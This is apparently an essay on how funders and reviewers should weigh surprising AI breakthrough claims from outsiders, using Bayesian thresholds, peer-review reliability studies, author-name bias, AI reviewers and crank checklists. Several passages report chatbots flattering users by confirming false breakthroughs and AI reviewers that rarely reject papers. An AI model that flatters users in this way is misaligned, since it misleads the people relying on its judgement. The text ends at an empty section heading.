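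A hundred more tests of this kind wouldn't help, because the leak would still be there. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models the same problem in police line-ups. It assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up badly, in which case 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. After the first few, each extra witness lowers the probability of guilt, because a badly run line-up becomes a more likely explanation for the agreement. When every check on a strange AI result comes back perfect, it's worth asking whether the checks share a flaw.

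Daryl Bem reported nine studies as evidence for precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. According to *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, the effect's implausibility was the clearest sign that it wouldn't replicate. Because one researcher ran all nine studies, they could share a fault, so their likelihood ratios shouldn't simply be multiplied.

The same arithmetic limits how much any one source of evidence can raise a claim's probability. If 5% of false claims come with perfect-looking logs, charts and videos, then such material can't have a likelihood ratio above 20, and it can't raise a claim's probability from 2% to more than 29%. This limit is the same whether the people making those false claims are frauds or honest people with a bug in their evaluation code.

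*A defense of Columbo* (2010) gives an example in which someone draws a ball from one of two boxes, and a white ball favours the first box by about 13 to 1. If the observer only hears the colour from a person who lies one time in six, the ratio falls to about 4 to 1. The paper also compares one very strong piece of evidence with ten weaker, independent pieces that together are equally strong if lying is ruled out. Once lying is possible, the strong piece loses most of its force, while the ten weaker ones lose little.

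The limit applies only to evidence that depends on trusting the claimant. It doesn't apply to a counterexample that anyone can check with algebra software, or to a Lean proof once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem. Model weights fall in between, because anyone can run them but the claimant may have trained them on the test questions.

### When to fund

A funder doesn't have to believe a claim to back it. Let *L* be the loss if the claim is false and *G* the net gain if it is true. With probability *p* that the claim is true, funding brings an expected gain of *pG* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. It is worthwhile when

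*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

Laplace gave the same advice for the conduct of life in general. Doctors use a version that Pauker and Kassirer devised in the 1970s for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The doctor treats when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). This is the funder's formula with *B* in place of *G* and *H* in place of *L*.

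If funding a false claim would lose $1 million and funding a true one would gain $20 million, to use round numbers, the threshold for funding is a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Based on a self-reported score, the developer's claim had a 3% chance of being true, so the funder should refuse it. After the hidden test the chance was 38%, so the funder should accept, even though the claim is still more likely false than true.

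The formula also shows that the evidence is enough when its likelihood ratio is at least (*L*/*G*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is now the prior. That minimum is about 2.5 for a 2% prior and about 25 for a 0.2% prior. Someone who wants to be 95% sure before publicly endorsing the same 2% claim needs a ratio of 931, so a claim can deserve a grant on much weaker evidence than a public endorsement would require.

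### Paying for a test first

At 3%, besides saying yes or no, the funder can pay for the hidden test and fund the project only if the model passes.

Funding the project without the test would lose $376,000 on average, and refusing would gain nothing. If the funder buys the test, the claim has a 2.4% chance of being true and passing. With a gain of $20 million, that chance is worth $475,000 on average. The claim also has a 3.9% chance of being false and passing anyway, which costs $39,000 on average. The difference is about $436,000, so the funder should buy the test at any price below that.

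The value falls very quickly if the claim is less likely or the prize is smaller:

| Prior | Gain if true | Needed to fund | After a pass | Value of the test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | 4.8% | 38% | $436,000 |
| 0.2% | $20 million | 4.8% | 5.7% | $8,000 |
| 2% | $2 million | 33% | 38% | $8,700 |
| 0.2% | $2 million | 33% | 5.7% | nothing |

Making either number ten times smaller cuts the value of the test about fiftyfold, because the expected gain drops from $475,000 to about $48,000 while the cost of false passes stays near $39,000. In the last row, the funder would refuse even after a pass, so there is no reason to test.

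*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* argues that a medical test is useful only if its result is likely to change what the doctor does. There are therefore two cut-offs for the probability of disease, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* defines for general practitioners. Below the lower one the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. For the $20 million claim, the cut-offs are about 0.25% and 19% if the hidden test is free, and about 0.6% and 18% if it costs $50,000.

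The upper cut-off implies that the funder had no reason to wait for the retraining that raised the claim's probability from 38% to 83%. If the retraining had failed, the probability would have dropped to 12%, still well above 4.8%, so the funder would have paid the grant either way. If the gain were only $2 million, the retraining could change the decision and would be worth about $406,000.

These sums also affect who should supply the evidence. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) argues that the maxim has kept money from the search for alien technology, so the evidence it demands is never gathered. An outsider who can't afford computing can be stuck in the same way. If the test is worth $436,000 to the funder, telling the developer to come back with better evidence is a poor response. But the paper goes too far in suggesting that enough investment would make the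 evidence ordinary. Spending more can produce better evidence, but it doesn't in itself make a claim more likely to be true.

### What if the promised gain is enormous?

The threshold's obvious weakness is that *G* often comes from the person asking for money. If the developer rewrites the pitch so that the $20 million gain becomes $20 billion, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.005%, and almost any claim qualifies. Under the formula, the funder should even skip the hidden test, because it wrongly fails a fifth of true claims and the gain is now too big to risk losing. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes religious belief a good bet, however weak the proofs.

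Laplace replied to Pascal with the example of an urn holding *N* numbered balls and a witness who profits from announcing that the highest one was drawn. If the witness lies a tenth of the time and half of the lies name the highest number, the probability that the announcement is true is below 1/(1 + *N*/20). That is less than 2% for a thousand balls and about 0.002% for a million. If the prize is as large as the number, its expected value stays below 20 however many balls the urn holds, because the probability falls as the prize grows.

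This is a good argument against taking a pitch at face value, but it depends on every ball in the urn being equally likely, so that the chance of drawing the top number shrinks exactly as fast as the number grows. Nobody knows whether breakthroughs in AI work like that. If the probability of very large gains falls more slowly than their size grows, the expected value keeps rising and the objection still holds.

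Djulbegovic and colleagues identify a more basic mistake, which is to use the threshold formula when the probability and the payoff are not independent. For a funder, *p* must be the probability of a gain as large as the payoff in the formula, not the probability that the idea has some merit. The Next Web quotes the researcher Will Depue making this distinction about the startup Subquadratic, which may have built "something real and useful" without solving the larger problem it said it had solved. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of a $2 million gain and a 0.1% chance of the promised $2 billion. Multiplying 10% by $2 billion gives an expected gain of $200 million. Multiplying each gain by its own probability and adding the results gives $2.2 million, which is far more sensible, although $2 million of it still comes from the outcome that is hardest to estimate.

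Laplace also discusses Daniel Bernoulli's idea that extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot. By this rule, someone with 200 francs shouldn't stake more than nine on a coin game whose average payout is infinite. An investor can apply this reasoning directly. It suits a charity less well, because a benefit spread over millions of people doesn't lose value the way extra money does for one person. A charity can still limit the share of its budget that goes to long shots, because the next applicant can also claim a $20 billion payoff.

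The simplest protection is for someone other than the claimant to estimate *G* from what comparable results have been worth, before reading the claimant's figure. The funder can then divide that estimate by ten and check whether the decision changes. After the hidden test, the funder should still fund the developer, but only narrowly, because 38% is not far above the 33% that a $2 million gain requires. With a $2 million gain, the retraining is worth up to $406,000, so a funder who doubts the $20 million figure has a good reason to pay for the retraining before paying the grant.

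## How well do expert reviewers recognise real advances, and do they penalise outsiders?

Few judges can commission a hidden test like the one that raised the probability of the unknown developer's claim from 3% to 38%. Most ask an expert to read the paper or proposal and give an opinion. That opinion has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence, but nobody seems to have measured it directly for outsiders' claims. Researchers have measured how often reviewers agree with each other, how well their scores predict later success, and how much an author's name sways them. Nearly all the people whose work was reviewed in these studies had university posts and knew the conventions of their field, so the results apply only partly to outsiders.

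### Two committees, one paper

Machine learning has some of the best data on agreement between reviewers, because NeurIPS, one of its largest conferences, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They duplicated about 10% of submissions, and 166 papers went through both committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 papers (26%). Each accepted 43 or 44 papers, but only 22 were on both lists, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half the programme. Two committees choosing at random would have shared about a quarter of their picks.

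The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% if the choices had been random. Some of those papers were borderline, and the figure drops to 16% if near misses count as agreement.

When one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% when the first rejected it. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 as evidence that a second committee would accept the paper. It is probably weaker evidence that the result is correct, since reviewers rarely rerun the code.

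The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 for talks and other special billing and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. These choices are more subjective because they depend partly on whether a paper would interest a broad audience. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. Authors were no better at judging their own work. Their median estimate of their chance of acceptance was about 70%, nearly three times the real rate, and in about a third of cases co-authors disagreed over which of their joint papers was better.

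Reviewers disagree partly because they notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the 2021 reviews down into separate criticisms. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually find. Only a third of one committee's criticisms also came up in the other. Of the criticisms that a reader could check against the paper, 18% were plainly wrong. A language model judged this from the final version of each paper, so some of those criticisms may have been right about the version the reviewers read. A funder who is shown an outsider's old rejection letter should check the specific criticisms before giving them any weight.

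### Is reviewing getting worse?

In *The Review Lottery*, independent researcher Feilian Huang (2026) estimated the same disagreement without duplicating any reviews, by fitting a statistical model to nine years of public scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The model puts disagreement between two committees at 20 to 25% from 2017 to 2025, with no reliable trend. These estimates are probably low. For the NeurIPS 2021 papers that reached a decision, the model predicts 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6%.

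Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) are more pessimistic in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. In their model of the scores reviewers gave before authors replied, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, which had 40,458 papers under review by November 2026. They then simulated a conference that accepts 32% of papers, and counted a paper as deserving acceptance if it would rank in the top 32% over a great many reviews. About 67.5% of the accepted papers met that standard in 2023 and 58.5% in 2027. The risk of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

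Those figures also give a likelihood ratio. In the 2023 simulation, a paper that belonged was about 4.4 times as likely to be accepted as one that didn't, and by 2027 the ratio had fallen to 3.0. "Belonging" means that reviewers on average would like the paper, so the ratio for correct versus incorrect papers could be quite different.

At least through 2025, reviewers of the same paper differed about as much as before, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause. They gave fewer clear accepts, though, and more papers bunched around the cutoff. Most of the sharp drop in 2027 came from a change in the rules. ICLR moved to a four-level rating scale, and its papers received about three reviews each instead of nearly four.

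The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in final scores, because rebuttal and discussion pull the ratings together. Among 2025 ICLR papers that weren't withdrawn before a decision, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during rebuttal and discussion. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the typical score changes without giving reviewers new information, agreement rose but the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell from 61% to 58%. Real rebuttals do contain information, so the actual effect may be better. But at NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion hardly brought the committees closer.

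### Grant panels

Grant reviewers have a harder task, because they judge work that hasn't happened yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, doesn't release its reviews for study, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They found no agreement among reviewers about quality, and the result seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed.

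University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* explains why reviewers disagreed. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications with more listed weaknesses, but reviewers differed in the score they gave for a given number of weaknesses.

Discussion had the same effect in NIH grant review as at the conferences. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between separate panels. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together, but different panels converged on different answers.

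A good objection to the result of zero agreement is that all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so reviewers had to tell strong proposals from other strong proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, show how much this matters with 72 applications to an American biomedical programme. Across all 72, real differences between applications accounted for 37 to 43% of the variation in scores, depending on the method. When they kept only the best-rated applications, the estimates were low and sometimes zero. But including weak applications doesn't remove the problem, because agreement was still low when 412 scientists scored 48 NIH proposals, half of which had missed out on funding.

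*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Differences between applications explained 50 to 65% of the variation in scores, which is moderate reliability. The usual standard for good reliability is 75%, and going by earlier studies of single reviewers, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach it. Reviewers' tendency to score harshly or leniently accounted for only 3% of the disagreement, so adjusting for it wouldn't help much. Hand-picked subject experts agreed slightly less than general panel members, though the team had expected them to agree more.

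That last result means that even a well-chosen specialist's verdict, for or against, is a weak basis for settling a strange claim, because verdicts vary widely between specialists. The variation doesn't show that experts judge badly, since two specialists may each see a real problem that the other misses.

Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* compared pairs of reviewers using a hypothetical funding cutoff. Pairs agreed on 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and more expertise made no difference. Panels are therefore more useful for rejecting weak proposals than for identifying an exceptional one.

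### Do good scores predict later success?

Even if reviewers often disagree with one another, they might on average prefer the work that turns out to matter. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this in 2015 on about 130,000 funded NIH grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, in their study, a score one standard deviation worse than average was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work.

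Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%. Among these, scores hardly predicted productivity, with an accuracy of 0.54 on a measure where a coin toss gets 0.5. The little predictive power they had came from the top 2%.

Both results can be right, because scores predict output to some extent across the whole range of funded grants but hardly at all between 2% and 20%, where the NIH usually sets its funding cutoff. Even the link at the very top is hard to interpret, because top scores may go to people who are already famous and would be cited anyway. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, since unfunded projects have no output to count.

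Rejected papers usually appear somewhere else, so Cortes and Lawrence could study them too. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared reviewers' scores with citation counts. They found no correlation for the 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a margin of error of about the same size) and a weak but real one (0.22) for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

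Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects clear writing. If so, outsiders are at a disadvantage, because they may have a sound result but not know how the field expects them to present it.

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero found a similar pattern in medicine in 2015, when they studied 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The editors' decisions were sensible on the whole, since papers that got further through the process later received more citations. Yet the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers in the set, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

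Citations measure attention, which false claims can also attract. A more direct test of expert judgement is whether experts can predict which findings will replicate. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues tested this by letting psychologists bet on the results of planned replications. The market prices predicted the right outcome in 71% of cases, well above chance. The traders were answering a narrow question that would be settled by a set date. It is probably more useful to ask reviewers whether a result would hold up on new data than to ask them for a score out of ten.

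### Work that looks strange

Outsiders often say that reviewers punish new ideas, and there is good evidence that grant reviewers do. In 2016 Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl reported an experiment at a research university in which 142 evaluators each scored the same 15 medical proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, presumably because they could see more of the problems.

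Panels can put unusual projects at a further disadvantage. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues ran two experiments, published in 2022, in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw scores they believed came from other reviewers. Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. An unusual project is more likely to have at least one hostile reviewer, so sharing scores can hurt it more.

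The findings are different for journals, where reviewers judge finished work. *Is novel research worth doing?* found that reviewers' recommendations at 49 journals had little to do with how novel a paper was. In physics, reviewers favoured papers that were novel in some respects and conventional in others. Novel papers also received slightly more citations in their first year. That is somewhat at odds with a 2017 study by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan of research articles published in 2001. They found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but less likely over the first few years, and tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

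The two studies may have reached different results because they define novelty differently. Wang and colleagues counted new combinations of journals in a paper's reference list. By that measure, an outsider who claims to have solved alignment but cites the usual papers would look conventional. None of this research covers claims that are startling because of their size, the kind that worries funders most.

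My reading of the grant results is that some of the caution is justified.

Novel projects fail more often than conventional ones, and new methods have a low base rate of success. But a reviewer who marks a proposal down for being unfamiliar, and then marks it down again because a colleague did the same, penalises it more than those rates justify.

### The author's name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's identity affects peer review. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. The experiment collected 534 reports. All reviewers received the same paper, but some saw Smith's name, some saw Inoua's and some saw no name.

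The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, because the name couldn't affect who agreed to review. Of those who saw Inoua's name on the manuscript, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to recommend accepting the paper outright or after minor changes (59%, compared with 10% for Inoua's).

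Putting Inoua's name on an anonymous manuscript halved its odds of getting past the first round, and putting Smith's name on it roughly tripled them. The odds were about 6.5 times as high with Smith's name as with Inoua's, a larger ratio than the 3.3 associated with acceptance by a NeurIPS committee. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name were also less inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions, though the data and conclusions were identical.

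The experiment used only one paper, in one field. Inoua, the unknown author, had a university post and a Nobel laureate as a co-author, so the experiment compares a famous insider with an obscure one. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were milder, and the penalty relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

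The main evidence from computing is smaller and closer to ordinary practice. The chairs of a 2017 conference on web search gave each paper to four reviewers, two of whom could see who had written it. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found that knowing the authors multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. Reviewers who could see names also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers and leaned towards those from top institutions. The experiment stopped before reviewers discussed the papers, so we don't know how many final decisions would have changed.

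Both experiments compare more and less prominent researchers. The closest test of how reviewers treat an unknown researcher is probably an old study by Peters and Ceci, which Tomkins and colleagues describe. With the original authors' permission, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve papers by prestigious psychologists to the journals that had already published them, using invented names and institutions. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the papers were resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went through full review, often citing serious flaws in method. The study had no comparison group, though, and journals that disagree with each other half the time might have rejected many of those papers under the real names too.

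In an experiment at the *American Economic Review*, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who either could or couldn't see who the author was. Authors at the highest and lowest ranked institutions did about as well either way, but authors outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were. Many of them presumably worked at places like central banks, which economists respect, so the result may not extend to somebody with no affiliation.

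Evidence on newcomers is mixed too. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared computer science conferences and found fewer papers by newcomers to the venue at those that show reviewers the authors' names. The gap was widest for people who had already published elsewhere, which looks more like a preference for familiar researchers than doubt about inexperience. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports on a field study at a psychology conference in which early-career authors scored slightly worse when reviewers couldn't see their names. Differences between individual reviewers had by far the biggest effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* also found less bias than the Nobel experiment would suggest.

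Well-known authors clearly benefit from their fame. The evidence that obscurity hurts is weaker and depends on the setting. Where the number of slots is fixed, the distinction hardly matters, because each slot a famous author gets through name recognition leaves one fewer for everyone else.

### AI reviewers

Conferences already use language models in reviewing, officially or not. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) classed 21% of sampled NeurIPS reviews from 2024, and 17% of those from 2025, as written with a model's help. Models can read papers at any hour without tiring, so a forum moderator or small foundation might hope to use one to give outsiders' claims a first read.

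The largest official test of AI peer review so far was at the AAAI 2026 conference, where organisers supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which people preferred the AI reviews on several counts, including technical accuracy. The system was also better than an ordinary language model at finding errors that researchers had planted in published papers. That ability helps when a claim is false, but the test doesn't show whether the system can recognise a surprising claim that is true.

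Model reviewers also agree with each other more than people do. *APRES* (2026) had models rank papers, treated the top quarter as accepted, and found that both different models and two runs of the same model were significantly more consistent than human committees. This consistency could have drawbacks, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence gave the example of two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references, which would agree perfectly and make the same mistakes. When reviewers make different mistakes, a rejected author can try another venue. At least 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared elsewhere. If every venue relied on the same model, an outsider whose work it misjudged would get the same answer everywhere.

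Liu and colleagues cite research showing that AI reviewers put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, and that authors can game them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models rarely give negative verdicts. That makes them a poor filter when perhaps one claim in twenty is true, because polished false papers will get through along with the real one.

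Giving reviewers a checklist may work better than replacing them. Liu's team used past reviews to build a list of checkable questions and had a model answer them. In simulations with 30 papers from each conference, this cut the error of a three-reviewer panel by 58% for NeurIPS and 21% for ICLR. In a trial with 20 human participants, it cut the error in ranking papers from 0.48 to 0.22. In the simulations, "error" means distance from the average opinion of many reviewers, so a checklist can't help if that average is wrong, as it may well be for an unexpected claim.

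Two conferences have set up randomised trials of human reviewers' use of language models. ICML's, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), assigned 1,920 reviewers to either a conservative or a permissive policy on using the models, and 940 papers had a reviewer from each group. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* assigns reviewers to no model, open-ended access to one, or access with more structured guidance, and area chairs grade the reviews without knowing which group they came from. These trials can show whether a model improves reviews, but better reviews may not mean that reviewers are better at recognising work that later proves right.

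### What hiding the name can fix

Hiding the author's name removes the boost that Smith's name gave his paper and some of the penalty that Inoua's name brought. It doesn't stop reviewers from noticing different faults, which is the bigger source of error in nearly every study here, and it may even make them disagree more. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see names, and that the lowest-ranked third of research groups gained nothing from anonymity. One possible explanation is that reviewers were already treating little-known authors as more or less anonymous.

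Anonymous review also hides some identities better than others. Tomkins and colleagues mention software that could identify who wrote an anonymous paper 40 to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for people with a hundred or more publications. Outsiders have no such publication record, so they are still at a disadvantage if a reviewer can guess who wrote the well-known group's paper but not theirs.

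Making anonymity optional is worse. The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* describes a physics publisher that encouraged but did not require authors to remove their names. Among 156,015 submissions, more prestigious authors were less likely to do so, which makes a missing name a hint that the author is less prestigious.

The rule comes too late to matter for many outsiders. arXiv asks for an endorser before it posts a newcomer's paper, and LessWrong has special rules for first-time writers, so both consider who the author is before anyone reads the work closely. Investors usually meet the founder before they see any evidence.

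There is also a real argument for looking at the name. *The Peer Review Process* notes that it lets a reviewer check the author's reliability and compare the paper with earlier work. A record is evidence whenever people with such records turn out to be right more often. Suppose that 30% of claims by established groups to have beaten a strong method hold up, and 5% of claims by strangers. The odds differ by a factor of eight, which is as large as the effect of swapping Smith's name for Inoua's. A funder who ignored a difference like that would waste a lot of money. (Those two percentages are only for illustration, as nobody has counted either group.)

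Reviewers count an author's lack of a record twice if they start with a low probability for the claim and then also discount its evidence. Suppose a stranger's claim starts at 5% and its evidence deserves a likelihood ratio of 20, which should raise the probability to 51%. As the Nobel experiment suggests, a reviewer who knows the author is unknown may read the same evidence as half as strong, which raises the probability to only 34%.

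Funders can avoid this by splitting the job. One person removes the names and has a technical reviewer judge only the evidence, preferably by estimating how often a false claim would produce results like these. Someone else sets the base rate, using the author's record if there is one, and then combines the two. This doesn't work for evidence that depends on trusting the claimant, such as a log file or a recorded demonstration.

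## Which warning signs are worth using on a first reading?

Giving one reader the evidence and another the base rate takes hours, but most submissions from strangers get only minutes. Triage here means that a moderator or grant officer quickly decides which submissions deserve a proper reading.

LessWrong moderators skim and reject about a dozen machine-written posts a day. One moderator defended this practice to a user who wanted the site to accept AI-drafted prose by linking to twelve posts from the previous twelve hours and inviting the user to work out which had any merit. At half an hour per post, that would have taken six hours, whereas the moderators spend about a minute on each.

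On a first reading, a warning sign is worth using if a reader can spot it in about a minute and it is much more common in false claims than in true ones. Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive and 50 are true. If a sign appears in 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, a reader who rejects everything with that sign rejects 570 false claims and 5 true ones. Of the 425 left, 45 are true, so the share of true claims rises from 5% to about 11%.

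Now suppose the sign is the lack of an academic post, and 90% of both the true and the false claims have it. Rejecting every submission with the sign leaves 100, of which 5 are true. The share of true claims is still 5%, and the reader has lost 45 of the 50 true claims. Both sets of rates are made up, but most outsiders do lack an academic post, so the sign can't distinguish between them.

### Five checklists

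Gruenberger (1962), in *A Measure for Crackpots*, listed thirteen traits for telling scientists from cranks. Some describe the work, such as controlled experiments and results anyone can verify. Others describe the person, such as humility, paranoia or the "Fulton non sequitur", the argument that an idea must be good because people also laughed at Fulton's steamboat. Gruenberger tried the list on a recognised scientist, a discredited crank and advocates of extrasensory perception. Everyone already agreed about the first two, so the exercise couldn't show how well the list would work on a new claim.

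The best-known list of warning signs is John Baez's *The Crackpot Index* (1998). Baez, a mathematical physicist, had long moderated a physics newsgroup. He gives 50 points for claiming a revolutionary theory without concrete testable predictions, 40 for comparing yourself to Galileo and 20 for suggesting that you deserve a Nobel prize. A logically inconsistent statement adds only 3 points, so six of them count for less than one suggestion that you deserve a Nobel. The index is half a joke. Caldwell adapted it for a mailing list about prime numbers in *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, and he says his version is half a joke too, but he still thinks it contains serious signs. He also subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a related area, which helps insiders.

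Scott Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) is more useful for AI claims because Aaronson, a computer scientist, ignored who the author was and looked only at the text. He wanted a way to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. People had been asking him about a paper on graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Three commenters told him the paper looked good, and then its author retracted the claim.

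Several of Aaronson's signs concern the argument itself. The authors may misunderstand the question, or promise a proof in the abstract but say by the end that the method "seems to work". The paper may contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it. Aaronson spent four months proving one such result, and he later used it to reject a paper or two without reading them.

Another of his signs is an argument that would also prove something false. A commenter who reviews attempts to prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, recalled one such argument. It would also have shown that 2SAT, a logic problem with a well-known fast algorithm, takes exponential time. When the commenter pointed this out, the author replied that a key step didn't apply to 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm.

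DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses a list of questions for the proposer instead of a list of faults. *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists the eight questions, which George Heilmeier, a former director, devised. They include what you are trying to do (with no jargon), how people do it today and what the limits are, what is new in your approach, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. The questions about cost, duration and who would benefit matter for a grant but don't help a reviewer tell whether a finished result is true.

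The newest list, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), is for claimants who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). In the typical case, the chatbot confirms the breakthrough over a long conversation, and the idea mixes several fields and uses words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" or "coherence". The chatbot may also have assured the person that they aren't crazy, or that their doubts show the idea is valid.

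Nobody appears to have measured how accurate any of these lists is. Aaronson says that his first sign, not using the typesetting system TeX, catches at least 60% of wrong breakthrough claims, but that is an impression. The calculation about the 1,000 submissions would also require the share of correct papers that lack TeX, which his figure doesn't provide.

### Signs of truth and signs of status

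Some warning signs are evidence about whether the claim is true. Others mostly show whether the author belongs to the right community, and a reviewer who starts from a low base rate for strangers has already taken that into account.

| Sign | Bears mainly on | Value now that chatbots are common |
|---|---|---|
| No possible result would count against the claim | Truth | Still high |
| No comparison with the best existing method | Truth | High, though a chatbot can invent a comparison |
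| Unexplained conflict with a proven limit | Truth | Still high |
| Sums of quantities in different units | Truth | Probably a little lower, as models improve |
| References that don't exist | Whether the author checked the work | High |
| No TeX, or clumsy formatting | Status | Almost none |
| No university post or publications | Status | Already in the base rate |
| Boasting, capital letters, comparisons with Galileo | Mostly status | Lower, since a chatbot can remove them |

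A conflict with a proven limit is the quickest of these warning signs to use, when one applies. Suppose someone announces a program that can examine any other program and always tell whether it will do something harmful. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The announced program could be used to decide this, so the claim must be false or must cover fewer programs than it seems to. An author who knows the field will say which programs it covers.

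A warning sign is weaker when it rests only on the expectation that someone would already have found an easy solution. Aaronson uses two signs of this kind. He doubts papers whose techniques seem too weak for the problem, and papers that go into technicalities without a new idea. He calls the first his hardest sign to apply, though often the decisive one. A commenter argued that a famous paper giving a fast test for prime numbers showed both faults. Aaronson disagreed, because he saw a big new idea in it and a reason why nobody had tried it earlier. Two knowledgeable people had applied the same signs to a correct paper and reached opposite answers. The expectation is also probably less reliable than it was in 2008, because AI systems can now try far more routine manipulations than a mathematician would have patience for.

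Mismatched units are a warning sign that needs some care in machine learning. Adding seconds to a "level of meaningness", an example from the discussion of eggsyntax's guide, is nonsense. But engineers often add a model's error to its running time when they want a system that is both accurate and fast, which is fine if the formula includes a coefficient that converts seconds into units of error.

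### What chatbots changed

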